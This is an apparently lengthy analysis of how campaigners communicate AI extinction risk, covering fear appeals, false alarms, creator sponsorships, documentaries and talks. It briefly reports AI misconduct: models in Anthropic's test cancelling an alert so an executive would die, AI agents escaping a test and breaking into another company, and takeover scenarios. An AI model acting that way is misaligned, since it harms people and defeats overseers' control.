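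If group B supported the international limit more than group A did, starting with jobs and children would look like a good way to reach people who avoid talk of extinction. If B asked only for age checks while D supported the limit as well, campaigners could still start with present harms but would have to explain the connection themselves. If C sent the most letters about the limit, even though most people found its text the least appealing, Soares would have been right about what to say, though the Seismic test would still have correctly identified what people like to hear.

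## Fear, hope and the belief that action can help

Whichever danger a speaker starts with, she has to decide how much to frighten her audience and whether to offer a remedy. In psychology, a fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by frightening them. Health campaigns have used fear appeals for decades, for example by putting pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. According to Worthington's *Fear Appeals*, researchers now most often explain them with the extended parallel process model. The communication scholar Kim Witte proposed the model in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), partly to explain why some fear appeals fail.

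In Witte's model, people first judge the threat, meaning how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems small, they never consider the proposed response. If it seems large, they become afraid and consider both response efficacy, the belief that the response would work, and self-efficacy, the belief that they can carry it out.

A smoker who fears cancer will try to quit if she believes that quitting would protect her and that she can manage it. Witte calls this danger control. If she thinks she could not last a week without cigarettes, she will deal with her fear instead, perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that doctors exaggerate. Witte calls this fear control. The Communication Initiative, a network for people who run health and development campaigns, expects that an advertisement that only frightens people will fail on smokers but work on non-smokers,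 who find the advice easy to follow.

Suppose Denise hears one of two messages about AI. Both say that companies are racing to build systems more capable than people, and that some of their own scientists see a serious chance that these systems will kill everyone. The first message ends there. The second adds that the government could require independent tests before release, as it does for medicines. It also tells her that her representative will soon vote on a bill to do this, and that the representative's office counts calls from voters.

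If Denise finds the danger far-fetched, the ending makes no difference, because she has already stopped listening. If she believes it, the first message leaves her frightened with nothing to do. She may tell herself that it is only science fiction, or that there is no point worrying about something that would kill everyone. A pollster who rang that evening might record her as unconcerned. The second message proposes a phone call. She knows she can make one, but she may doubt that calls change votes, that the bill would make AI safe or that it would bind companies in China.

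The 2023 extinction statement resembled the first message because it gave ordinary readers nothing to do. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the weak public response to such warnings partly through terror management theory. A simpler explanation, based on Witte's model, is that the warnings came without a remedy.

### What one person can do about AI

A smoker can lower her own risk by quitting, but nobody can lower their own risk of an AI catastrophe by giving up chatbots, because the danger depends on what a few companies and governments do. For AI, people's belief that they can get something done by acting together, which the psychologist Albert Bandura called collective efficacy, is therefore more important than their belief in what they can do alone.

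Collective efficacy can be low when self-efficacy is high. Denise knows she can sign a petition, but she may think a million signatures would change nothing. The Minnesota truck driver who told the Associated Press that he could do nothing to control AI was probably right about himself, but he might have answered differently if the reporter had asked what all the country's truck drivers could do together.

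Someone who believes that a campaign will succeed may still stay at home because she expects it to succeed without her. The psychologist Martijn van Zomeren and his colleagues have therefore also studied the belief that one's own contribution helps the group reach its goal. A speaker can address this belief by explaining how each additional person helps, for example by saying that a legislator has asked to hear from 200 constituents and has heard from 140.

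### How well fear appeals work

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. It compared the attitudes, intentions and behaviour of people who received a frightening message with those of people who received a milder one or none. The frightening messages moved people towards the recommended position by 0.29 standard deviations on average. This means that about 61% of the people who saw the frightening message ended up closer to its advice than the average person in the comparison group. If the messages had no effect, that figure would be 50%.

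*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) covers only intentions and behaviour, in 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, and separates self-efficacy from response efficacy. The table gives effects in standard deviations.

| Meta-analysis | Information in the frightening message | Effect with it | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Either kind of efficacy | 0.43 | 0.21 |
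| Bigsby and Albarracín | The response works | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | You can carry it out | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Both meta-analyses support offering a remedy, but they also conflict with part of Witte's model. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a guide for health communicators, warns that frightening messages can backfire if they don't explain how to reduce the risk. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages without efficacy information worked about half as well as the others but did not backfire on average. The model also says people need to believe both that the response works and that they can carry it out, a belief called self-efficacy. Bigsby and Albarracín found that telling people they could carry it out added nothing. This finding is less secure, because only one of the studies they collected had varied self-efficacy on its own. If it holds for AI,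 a campaigner should spend less time telling people how easy it is to call Congress and more time explaining why a call would help.

Most of these comparisons are between different studies, so messages that offered a remedy may have been better in other ways too. Bigsby and Albarracín also analysed 19 comparisons in which researchers varied the remedy within one experiment. In these, the remedy raised intentions and behaviour by 0.79 standard deviations. Adding a remedy to a message that lacks one would probably have a smaller effect, because some of the comparison groups had read that the remedy was useless or difficult.

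In the 21 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues could use for the comparison, highly frightening messages did not work better than moderately frightening ones. The difference in effect was −0.05, with a margin of error of nearly 0.3. A speaker who has already said that billions of people could die probably gains little by describing how.

Averages can also hide messages that do harm. *Going with the Grain of Cognition*, a review of research on vaccination, cites an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues as a case where fear backfired. Parents who saw pictures of children with measles, mumps or rubella became more likely to say that vaccines cause autism.

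The largest doubt is whether these findings apply to AI. About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín studied were about health, where people can usually protect themselves. Messages about the environment, which depend more on collective action, had an effect of only 0.06. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 0.24 for environmental and social topics, but they counted attitudes as well as behaviour, and attitudes are easier to change. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured behaviour, and it found that fear did not affect how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

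### Gloomy messages about the climate

In 2011 Feinberg and Willer published an experiment in which 97 students read an article about global warming. Both versions of the article opened with the same facts, but one ended with the devastation to come and the other with possible technical solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is just became more sceptical about global warming after the gloomy ending and less sceptical after the hopeful one. Feinberg and Willer argued that these students doubted the disaster because the deaths of innocent people would contradict their belief in a just world. A second experiment, with 45 people, had similar results.

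Both samples were small. The gloomy article also offered no solutions, so the first experiment can't separate the effect of gloom from the effect of lacking solutions. Witte's model, which doesn't involve justice, would predict much the same result.

A far larger study, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), found that the effect of gloom depended on the outcome measured. It tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One intervention, which described the consequences of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style, raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other. But it lowered support for climate policy among people who started out sceptical or only moderately convinced.

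The gloomy message also seemed to reduce effort. Participants could have real trees planted by searching pages of numbers for particular combinations, and those who had read the message completed fewer pages. Some may have run out of patience, because the interventions that reduced tree planting were also the longest, but some of the negative effects remained when the researchers adjusted for time. The researchers suggest that people may have felt that planting a few trees was futile against so large a problem.

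A campaigner who judges her posts by how often people share them would therefore tend to favour the gloomiest ones, even if they put off sceptics and discourage more demanding action. She could learn more by counting how many people came to a meeting afterwards.

The climate studies also give some evidence about collective efficacy. In the study by Vlasceanu and colleagues, a message about successful collective action raised policy support among people whose belief in climate change was already moderate or strong. Danielle Goldwert and colleagues, including Vlasceanu, later tested 17 messages on more than 31,000 Americans. The message that most consistently increased advocacy combined collective efficacy with the emotional benefits of taking part, and it raised some kinds of advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. By contrast, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*,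 another test of many messages, found that telling people about their carbon footprints did not motivate them to change their behaviour.

### Fear and hope in messages about AI

For her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger ran an experiment on 1,200 Americans. Three groups each read a different version of an article explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fear version covered only the risks, the hope version stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope. A control group read none of these.

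| Outcome | Article with the largest effect | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk | Fear | 9% rated the risk "extremely high", against 2% of the control group |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Hope | All three articles raised support, and the differences between them could be chance |
| Support for a six-month pause | Fear | Readers who felt more hopeful supported a pause less |
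| Intention to read or talk about AI risk | Fear and hope | Both effects were small |

The rise from 2% to 9% amounts to about 20 people, since each group had around 300 members. Fear was also associated with more support for regulation, but readers of the hope article thought regulation would work better and found the article more credible. Roniger thinks this at least partly explains why the hope article did so well.

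Her result suggests that hope increases support for a policy when it makes that policy seem effective. A reader who learns that researchers are making progress on safety has less reason to want a pause. The hope article may therefore have helped the case for a regulator more than the case for a pause. Campaigners for a pause would have to show that a pause itself could work.

Roniger asks readers to interpret her results with caution. She tested many things without firm hypotheses, and wrote only one article for each emotion, so something else about the articles could explain the differences. She also did not randomly assign people to believe that regulation works, so those who already favoured regulation may have been more willing to call it effective. She measured opinions immediately after reading, so her results don't show whether those opinions lasted.

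*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a survey analysis, supports her on one point. It found that support for legal rules depended largely on whether people thought existing policy went far enough. Like Roniger's analysis of emotions, it shows which opinions go together but not which came first.

Campaigners can also misunderstand "hope", because people's hopes for AI are usually about its benefits. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) collected fears and hopes from 330 Americans. Participants mentioned better services, such as medical care, 74 times and help with repetitive tasks 65 times. They mentioned the fear of AI becoming uncontrollable 49 times, but none of the seven common hopes was that people would keep it under control. A speaker who praises AI's medical promise offers a different kind of hope from the one that seems to have helped in Oxford, and may give people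 a reason to oppose limits on AI.

More recent tests have not compared the same AI warning with and without a remedy. Hoes and Gilardi showed one group headlines about AI's benefits rather than ways to reduce the danger. The script Engagious tested in summer 2026 ended with specific laws, but no group heard it without them.

### Fatalism and distress

Some people accept a warning completely and conclude that nothing can be done. Pollsters would count these fatalists among the most concerned, but they may be no more useful to a campaign than people who dismiss the danger. Fatalism could help explain why a quarter of voters told The Argument that extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two issues. The pollsters did not ask these voters whether anyone could prevent extinction, so the voters may have had other reasons. Pollsters could find out by also asking whether people think public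 pressure could reduce the risk.

Warnings can also make people miserable, and there is little good evidence on how often AI warnings do so. Alkhalifah and colleagues reported in 2024 that 96% of 300 people who answered an online questionnaire in Saudi Arabia had a fear of death connected with AI, and that 93% felt anxiety about meaninglessness. Figures that high probably reflect the questionnaire more than the respondents' mental health. Ordinary polls don't help much either, because someone can be "very concerned" about AI without being distressed.

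Research on climate change shows how much distress a global threat can cause. In a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, published by Caroline Hickman and colleagues in 2021, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change. More than 45% said that their feelings about it harmed their daily lives, and over half agreed that humanity is doomed. The survey could not separate the effect of how campaigners talk from that of the floods, fires or heat that many respondents had lived through.

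Whether it is acceptable to cause such distress depends partly on whether the warning is true. If catastrophe is a real possibility, adults have a strong claim to hear about it, and many would be angry to learn that someone had kept it from them. A far-fetched warning distresses them needlessly. A young person who takes a short deadline literally might leave university or stop saving money, and will be worse off if the deadline passes without a catastrophe. A speaker has more reason for restraint when addressing a school than when addressing legislators, because children can do less about the danger and find it harder to judge the evidence.

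### What false alarms do to belief

People have predicted disaster from AI for decades, as one respondent to Rethink Priorities pointed out. Critics of today's warnings add that each predicted disaster that doesn't happen will make people less willing to listen to the next warning.

False alarms reduce fear in the laboratory. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told people to expect an electric shock and then cancelled it. When he threatened them again, they reacted less strongly.

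Studies of real warnings conflict on whether false alarms do harm. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where false alarms had been more common. But when JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states, the local rate of false alarms did not predict whether people took shelter. Residents did not know the rate and overestimated how accurate warnings were. People seem to forgive a false alarm if the forecaster had good reasons for the warning, especially when they have seen the damage a tornado can do.

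A weather service earns trust when people see the damage it predicted, but nobody would be left to credit a correct prediction of extinction. Anyone alive to judge such warnings will see only predictions that have not come true, even if the warnings helped prevent the disaster. Many people remember the year 2000 computer bug as a false alarm, although programmers had spent years correcting the software.

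Giving dates makes this worse. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe, and the dates for 48 of them had passed by the end of 2020. Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, said only that AI "could" kill humanity by the end of the decade, so he won't have been wrong if people are still here in 2031, but opponents will probably quote him as if he were. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade has the same problem, since it allows for a nearly 90% chance that no such catastrophe happens.

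A speaker who expects disaster soon cannot simply leave out the date, because it is part of why she thinks people should act now. She can, however, add predictions that people will be able to check, for example that within two years an AI agent being tested will do serious damage to a company not involved in the test. Listeners have a reason to take her larger claim more seriously if the prediction comes true, and both she and they have a reason to take it less seriously if it doesn't.

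### Stating uncertainty

Communicators often fear that listeners will stop trusting them if they admit doubt. In five experiments published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues gave 5,780 people figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Trust fell only slightly when the researchers added a numerical range, and fell more when they said in words that the figure was uncertain.

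Stating the odds may even protect a speaker from the effects of false alarms. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked people to use temperature forecasts to decide whether to treat roads against ice. Participants made better decisions and followed the advice more often when the forecast gave the probability of freezing. Reducing the number of false alarms helped much less.

Nobody can calculate the odds of an AI catastrophe in this way. Experts also disagree about the risk, and anyone speaking about AI has to mention that disagreement even though it may reduce the audience's belief and trust. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed research on uncertainty in science communication and found that disagreement among experts was the kind of uncertainty most likely to have this effect, while error ranges often did no harm.

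She can at least keep the doubt from spreading to well-established facts. She might say: "Experts disagree about whether AI could wipe us out. Some who build it put the chance above one in ten, and others think it is close to zero. But in July, AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company, and their owner took days to find out. I want independent inspectors to test these systems before release." The doubt applies only to the extinction estimate, and someone who puts that chance at zero could still support the inspectors.

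## Reaching people through creators, films and public events

Campaigners used to depend on journalists to carry a warning to the public, but many people now get their information in other ways. In a Reuters Institute survey published in 2025, 54% of Americans had used social media or video sites for news in the previous week, and 50% had watched television news. AI chatbots are a much less common news source so far, with about one American in ten using them for news often or sometimes, according to Pew Research Center.

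People on video sites often follow particular creators. In 1956 Donald Horton and Richard Wohl used the word "para-social" for the one-sided friendship that viewers can feel with a television host. Creators who have spent years talking into a camera at home probably encourage this feeling even more. Suppose Denise has watched the same woman review romance novels most evenings since 2023. Denise would skip a newspaper article about AI agents, but she would probably watch this woman talk about them for ten minutes, because she watches to see her, whatever the subject.

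A field experiment during the 2024 US election suggests that this loyalty can change opinions. Kirill Chmel and colleagues encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow progressive creators from August to December. Participants who were paid to keep up with the videos moved towards more liberal positions. They trusted creators who rarely posted about politics more than political creators, and each political video from the less political creators had a larger effect. Many participants would have watched less without the payments, but the result still gives AI campaigners a reason to approach creators who teach science or review books, as well as those who already post about AI.

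For about a decade, wealthy donors to AI safety spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to convince universities, governments and other elite institutions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. In a change of strategy, some of the movement's money now goes to videos aimed at the general public.

### What view counts measure

Reach is how many people come across a message, and attention is how much of it they take in. Persuasion is the difference between what they think afterwards and what they would have thought without it. Lasting change is the persuasion that remains weeks or months later. A view count is a rough measure of reach, because one person may watch twice and another may leave after a minute.

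ControlAI's experience shows how many people a group can reach through creators. The videos on its own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. A video it paid for on another channel received 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of *SciShow*, a science series from the YouTube star Hank Green, received 1.8 million (The Philadelphia Inquirer). ControlAI was paying to reach the creators' existing audiences. Many of those viewers would have watched whatever the creator posted that day, so the view counts are weak evidence that they were interested in AI.

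Other groups pay for creators' projects or training. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 projects since it opened a digital media fund in 2025, and it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required them to devote 60% of their posts during that time to AI's effects on society. One fellow, Janet Oganah, has followers in Britain, East Africa and the United States, about 70% of them women. She mostly discusses AI in relation to jobs, so she reaches people whom AI safety groups usually miss, though she may not warn them about extinction.

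80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, started a video channel in 2025. Chana and Floyd explained in *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* that the organisation had spent over a decade on newsletters, articles and long podcasts, but that "today's world calls for video". The first film dramatised *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development runs out of control. The team expected 15,000 to 50,000 views, but the film had 8.9 million by December 2025. A second film, about an episode in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", had 2.7 million. On average, people watched 29% of the first film and 35% of the second. The team says it has no good data on whether the films change what viewers do.

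A video with fewer views can prompt more people to act. In May 2025 the YouTube channel Siliconversations released a video made solely to get viewers to email their representatives about AI, using a tool that ControlAI had built. It got about 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails. Another ControlAI collaboration, with the animation channel Rational Animations, got about 1.4 million views but apparently led to far fewer emails. Siliconversations viewers may have been keener to begin with, so the request itself may not explain the whole difference.

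Political campaigns have had the same problem. NPR's *Campaigns are embracing influencers, but internet stardom doesn't always win votes* reports that Tom Steyer, a billionaire Democrat, spent tens of thousands of dollars on partnerships with political influencers in his bid for governor of California. He did not reach the general election. He might have done worse without the influencers' videos, so his defeat alone doesn't show that they failed.

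### What a minute of attention costs

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*, tried to work out which AI safety channels give donors the most for their money, much as the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health. They counted "quality-adjusted viewer-minutes":

views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The first three terms give the minutes people spent watching. Where creators did not supply data, Abramovitch and Chen assumed the average viewer saw 33% of a video. The last three terms are ratings. "Audience" is how influential the viewers are, "fidelity" is how important the message is and how well the video conveys it, and "alignment" is how closely the message matches what the donor wants said. Alignment can be negative if a video argues the opposite.

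By this measure, a dollar spent on a good AI safety channel bought 150 to 300 adjusted minutes. A dollar of YouTube advertising bought about 8 unadjusted minutes, and a dollar would pay someone earning the average world income to watch for 10. The comparison favors the channels because the ratings can multiply their minutes but not the advertisements'. For example, Abramovitch and Chen rated the audience of Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber, at 12, so each minute his viewers watched counts as 12 before the other two ratings are applied.

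The results were also sensitive to errors in the data. One creator replied that the estimate for his short clips was wrong by a factor of ten and that the estimate of his costs was too high. His own figures gave 389 adjusted minutes per dollar instead of 18. Abramovitch was willing to correct the viewing data but defended his cost estimate because it included weeks that creators had worked unpaid. The creator also said that viewers watched only about 12% of his most popular podcasts, roughly a third of what Abramovitch and Chen had assumed.

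Organisations now use such estimates to promote new programmes. Mox's *The Creator Fellowship* cited a figure of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar to advertise a paid three-month course for 20 creators. 80,000 Hours calculated that an hour of viewing cost it 11 cents for its first film and 39 cents for its second, including staff time. The value of that hour is much less certain than its cost. 80,000 Hours guessed that it was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website, a hundredfold range.

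Counting minutes also gives a devoted fan's hundredth minute the same weight as a newcomer's first, although the fan has probably heard it all before. A channel could therefore look very efficient even if most of its viewing time came from people it had convinced years ago.

### How "blackmail" became "murder"

Drew Spartz runs Species, a YouTube channel about AI safety with more than 300,000 subscribers. He says his video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment flopped at first, then went on to get 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder" (The Philadelphia Inquirer). YouTube may have started recommending the video for other reasons, but creators commonly find that titles matter a great deal, and the 80,000 Hours team considers its repeated testing of titles and preview images crucial.

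The word did have a basis in Anthropic's research. In one scenario, the invented executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and many of the AI models canceled the alert that would have brought help. Anthropic described the scenario as highly artificial, and nobody was in danger.

People who watch a video can learn such details, but most people who see its title never click on it. YouTube tells creators that half of all videos get clicks between 2% and 10% of the times it displays them. If the rate was 5% and every view came from such a click, a video with ten million views had its title displayed about 200 million times. About 190 million of those times, the person who saw the title learned only that AI and murder were somehow connected. So even when a video is accurate, a misleading title can misinform more people than the video reaches.

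Spartz could fairly answer that a video informs nobody if nobody watches it, but he had options besides the title that flopped and the one that shocked. "AI let its boss die in a test" is short and alarming, and it makes clear that the event was staged. A communicator who wanted to inform the public should have preferred a title like that even if it had reached six million people instead of ten million. One who wanted only to persuade would still have to consider what happens when an opponent looks up the experiment and finds that nobody died.

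Spartz has since moved from AI news towards stories about how superhuman AI might take over, because he thinks storytelling evokes "the most primal caveman emotion". Such videos don't have to mislead anyone if viewers can tell which parts have happened.

### Who paid for the video

Hank Green, whose series *SciShow* carried the episode sponsored by ControlAI, does not share the group's view of extinction. In a statement, he said he leans towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us", although he takes the opposing views seriously. In unsponsored videos on his personal channel, he has interviewed critics of AI hype as well as a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Viewers who trust Green could still easily have assumed from the sponsored episode that he was as worried as ControlAI.

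The charge that campaigners buy opinions is strongest when payment depends on the creator's conclusion. The Frame Fellowship's 60% rule set the subject of its creators' posts but, at least formally, left them free to be sceptical. A sponsor can influence creators less openly, because a creator who hopes for a second contract has a reason not to embarrass the sponsor. It can also choose creators who already agree with it. Their opinions are sincere, but viewers who hear from ten of them may not realise that one organisation selected them all.

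Secrecy makes the charge much worse. In March 2026 the House Oversight Committee's *Creator Collective Inquiry* (2026) demanded documents about Chorus, a programme that supported political influencers on the left, and raised concerns about "intentional efforts to mislead the public". The letter came from a Republican-led committee investigating its opponents, and it contains allegations, not findings. Even so, the creators had to answer questions about money when they wanted to talk about politics. A secret payment from an AI safety group would invite similar allegations from opponents, particularly those who already describe the warnings as the product of an industry.

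American rules on paid endorsements were written mainly for products, and the Federal Election Commission does not require influencers to reveal that a political campaign has paid them. An AI campaign that follows only the legal minimum may therefore disclose very little to viewers. However, a 2020 meta-analysis led by Martin Eisend found that labelling content as sponsored makes audiences more resistant to it and lowers its credibility.

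Viewers also learn less from the word "sponsored" when the sponsor is a campaign than when it is a mattress company, because everyone knows what a mattress company wants. A creator could say: "ControlAI paid for this video. It wants governments to ban superintelligent AI. It did not see my script." If ControlAI did see the script, the creator should say so.

### The AI Doc

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Roher, who was about to become a father, asks experts what AI will do to the world. The film-makers interviewed more than 40 people, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that appears in the film, hoped the film would be "kind of like 'An Inconvenient Truth'" for AI, according to WTOP News'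 *A group of Oscar winners set out to make the definitive AI* (2026).

*The AI Doc* had a small cinema audience. It took $646,020 in American ticket sales on its opening weekend and $1,271,825 in total, from two weeks in 786 cinemas (The Numbers, 2026). At about $12 a ticket, it sold a little over 100,000 tickets in total, and the average cinema sold around 70 on the opening weekend. The trailer has had 5.8 million views on YouTube, more than 50 times the number of tickets sold. By comparison, *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 film about climate change, took about $24 million in the United States.

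Most people who see the documentary will see it at home. It was on Netflix and other large streaming services by September, and Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) announced that "hundreds of millions of people" could now watch it conveniently. That figure counts everyone with access, whether or not they watched.

No published study seems to have measured whether the film changed anyone's mind, and critics disagree about whether it should. Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* argues that the film absorbs the panic about AI instead of investigating it, and cites a reviewer who wanted more pushback in the interviews. That criticism could apply to the interviews with executives as well as those with pessimists.

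Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc*, a page for people who have just seen the film, offers a discussion guide and invites them to join a movement. Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026) describes a screening at the college followed by a panel that included professors of mathematics and film. A discussion after the film lets viewers question what they have seen, but people who attend a university panel on AI have probably heard about the subject before.

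Research on *An Inconvenient Truth* suggests that a successful documentary can raise concern and prompt some action, but that the action may not last. The psychologist Jessica Nolan found that people who had just watched the film knew more, worried more and were more willing to cut their emissions. A month later, this willingness had not necessarily led to action. The economist Grant Jacobsen found that purchases of carbon offsets, which are payments to cancel out one's own emissions, rose by 50% in areas within ten miles of a cinema that showed the film, relative to other areas, in the two months after its release. He found little evidence that these buyers bought offsets again a year later.

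### The Day After

Campaigners who want a film to change history often mention *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million Americans watched it on ABC on 20 November 1983, roughly a thousand times the cinema audience of *The AI Doc*. President Reagan saw it before it aired and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a class of nuclear missiles.

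Researchers who surveyed viewers at the time found a much smaller effect than this story suggests. William Adams and colleagues found that opinion had moved surprisingly little, and subtitled their study "The Unexpected Results of a Televised Drama". Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman interviewed people before and after the broadcast. They found clearer effects on how much people thought and worried about nuclear war than on which policies they supported.

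Public opinion may have had little room to shift, since polls had already found majorities for a freeze on nuclear weapons and about a million people had demonstrated for disarmament in New York the year before. The film had also been in the news for weeks, so some people may have changed their minds before the first interview. ABC followed the film with a debate among prominent experts and officials, so it is hard to separate the film's effect from the debate's.

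A film can also matter by influencing one powerful person, an effect that surveys would miss. Reagan's diary supports the claim that *The Day After* upset him, but it is only weak evidence that the film produced the INF Treaty. He had disliked nuclear weapons for years and could not have signed anything without a willing Soviet leader. According to a popular story, the White House told the director, Nicholas Meyer, that his film had played a part, but Meyer later called the story a myth.

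*The Day After* also had the advantage that nearly half the country saw it on the same night and could talk about it the next morning. People usually watch a film on Netflix alone, on different evenings, after an algorithm recommends it based on their tastes.

### Talks and conversations

Unlike a video, a speaker in a room can answer questions. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer, practised explaining AI risk to strangers in bars, airports and taxis. He learned to drop technical terms and say, "I think we might all die", after which people usually wanted to hear more. He may overestimate their interest, though, because people could walk away and he may mainly remember those who stayed.

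Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied a more formal conversation. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes about why advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes. The audience asked questions for another 13. People answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event, including how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly severe if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

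The median answer rose from 50% to 70%. People chose from seven ranges, and 50% and 70% are the midpoints of two neighbouring ones, so the median can rise this much when only a few people near the middle change their answers. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 chose the same range again.

People new to the subject changed their answers most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine gave a higher answer afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of ten self-described experts, two gave a lower answer and none gave a higher one. Kestin and Soares think the experts may have been better able to follow the counterarguments, but two people are too few to support an explanation.

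The audience chose to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The change may be real for the people in the room, but it doesn't reliably show how the same talk would affect people who had not wanted to come. About 180 people attended, and half of them are missing from the comparison. Those who left early or skipped the second survey may have been less impressed.

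Without a control group, it is also unclear whether the talk caused the change even among these 89. Some people may have given a higher number because they had just thought about the question for an hour, or because they knew what the speaker hoped for. Soares is also an author of the study. If a talk has more applicants than seats, organisers could invite a random half to the first of two evenings and survey everyone before the second. Any difference between the two halves would then be due to the talk or to the experience of attending one.

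Wilson's study, *Effective AI Outreach*, also lacked a control group, and it had the further weakness of relying on participants to report how their own views had changed. Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four short texts about AI risk. He recruited 80 through a survey site for $125.71, and the other 20 were his friends and family. After about three minutes, 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks and 81% said it had made them more supportive of regulation. Wilson concluded that changing public opinion on AI is "highly tractable".

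Wilson did not ask participants what they thought before they read the text. He asked them afterwards whether it had changed their concern, but people are bad at judging this and may answer out of politeness. The options were "less concerned", "no change" and three degrees of "more concerned", so someone who ticked a box at random would have reported more concern 60% of the time. A story about gradually losing control to AI scored highest of the four texts, but the differences between them could be due to chance. Wilson calls the study a pilot, and it is useful for showing what a proper test would need to add.

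Conversation can change minds under stricter conditions. In 2016 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported an experiment in which canvassers in Miami talked with voters for about ten minutes about prejudice against transgender people. The canvassers listened without judging and asked voters to recall times they had been treated as different. A randomly chosen comparison group talked about recycling. The first group became less prejudiced, and the difference lasted at least three months. Nobody has shown that this works for AI, and few people have a comparable memory involving AI to draw on.

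### How many people one video might persuade

The effects of messages on a screen often fade faster. In 2006, Alan Gerber and colleagues persuaded Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign to run television advertisements at randomly chosen times and places. The advertisements strongly increased his support, but most of the effect disappeared within a week or two. Newspaper opinion articles had longer-lasting effects in experiments by Alexander Coppock and colleagues, where about half of the change in readers' views remained after a month. People probably think harder about a long article than about a television advertisement.

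These results allow a rough estimate of the *SciShow* episode's effect, which is the number of views multiplied by the share of viewers who are new to the argument, the share of those newcomers who change their minds, and the share of that change that lasts a month.

| | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 1,800,000 | 1,800,000 | 1,800,000 | Reported |
| New to the argument | 10% | 30% | 50% | Assumption, with no data |
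| Newcomers who change their minds | 1% | 5% | 10% | Assumption, guided by an experiment with articles |
| Change that lasts a month | 10% | 30% | 50% | Assumption, guided by studies of advertisements and opinion articles |
| People still persuaded | 180 | 8,100 | 45,000 | Product of the rows above |

The third row draws on Roniger's experiment, in which a frightening article raised the share of people who rated the risk "extremely high" by 7 percentage points. Many viewers leave a video early, so 5% may be too high. The estimate also counts every view as a different person, assumes that nobody who already knew the argument was affected, and leaves out anyone the episode made more sceptical.

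The high result is 250 times the low one, even though the number of views is undisputed. If the sponsorship had cost a hypothetical $100,000, each person still persuaded after a month would have cost about $2 in the high case, $12 in the middle case and $556 in the low case. The cost per minute watched would have been the same in all three.

A sponsor could replace the two most important guesses with measurements. It could recruit a few thousand people who don't follow *SciShow*, show a random half this episode and the other half an episode about something else, and question both groups the next day and a month later. YouTube already offers large buyers of ordinary advertisements a similar test, in which it withholds the advertisement from a random group of viewers and surveys both them and viewers who saw it.

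## Petitions, letters and protests as ways to act on concern

Most people who worry about AI and want a law against the danger do nothing to get one passed. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson described one reason, the collective action problem. A law that makes everyone safer protects people whether or not they campaigned for it, and one person's effort hardly changes whether it passes. Each person therefore has a reason to leave the work to others, even when they would all be better off if everyone helped.

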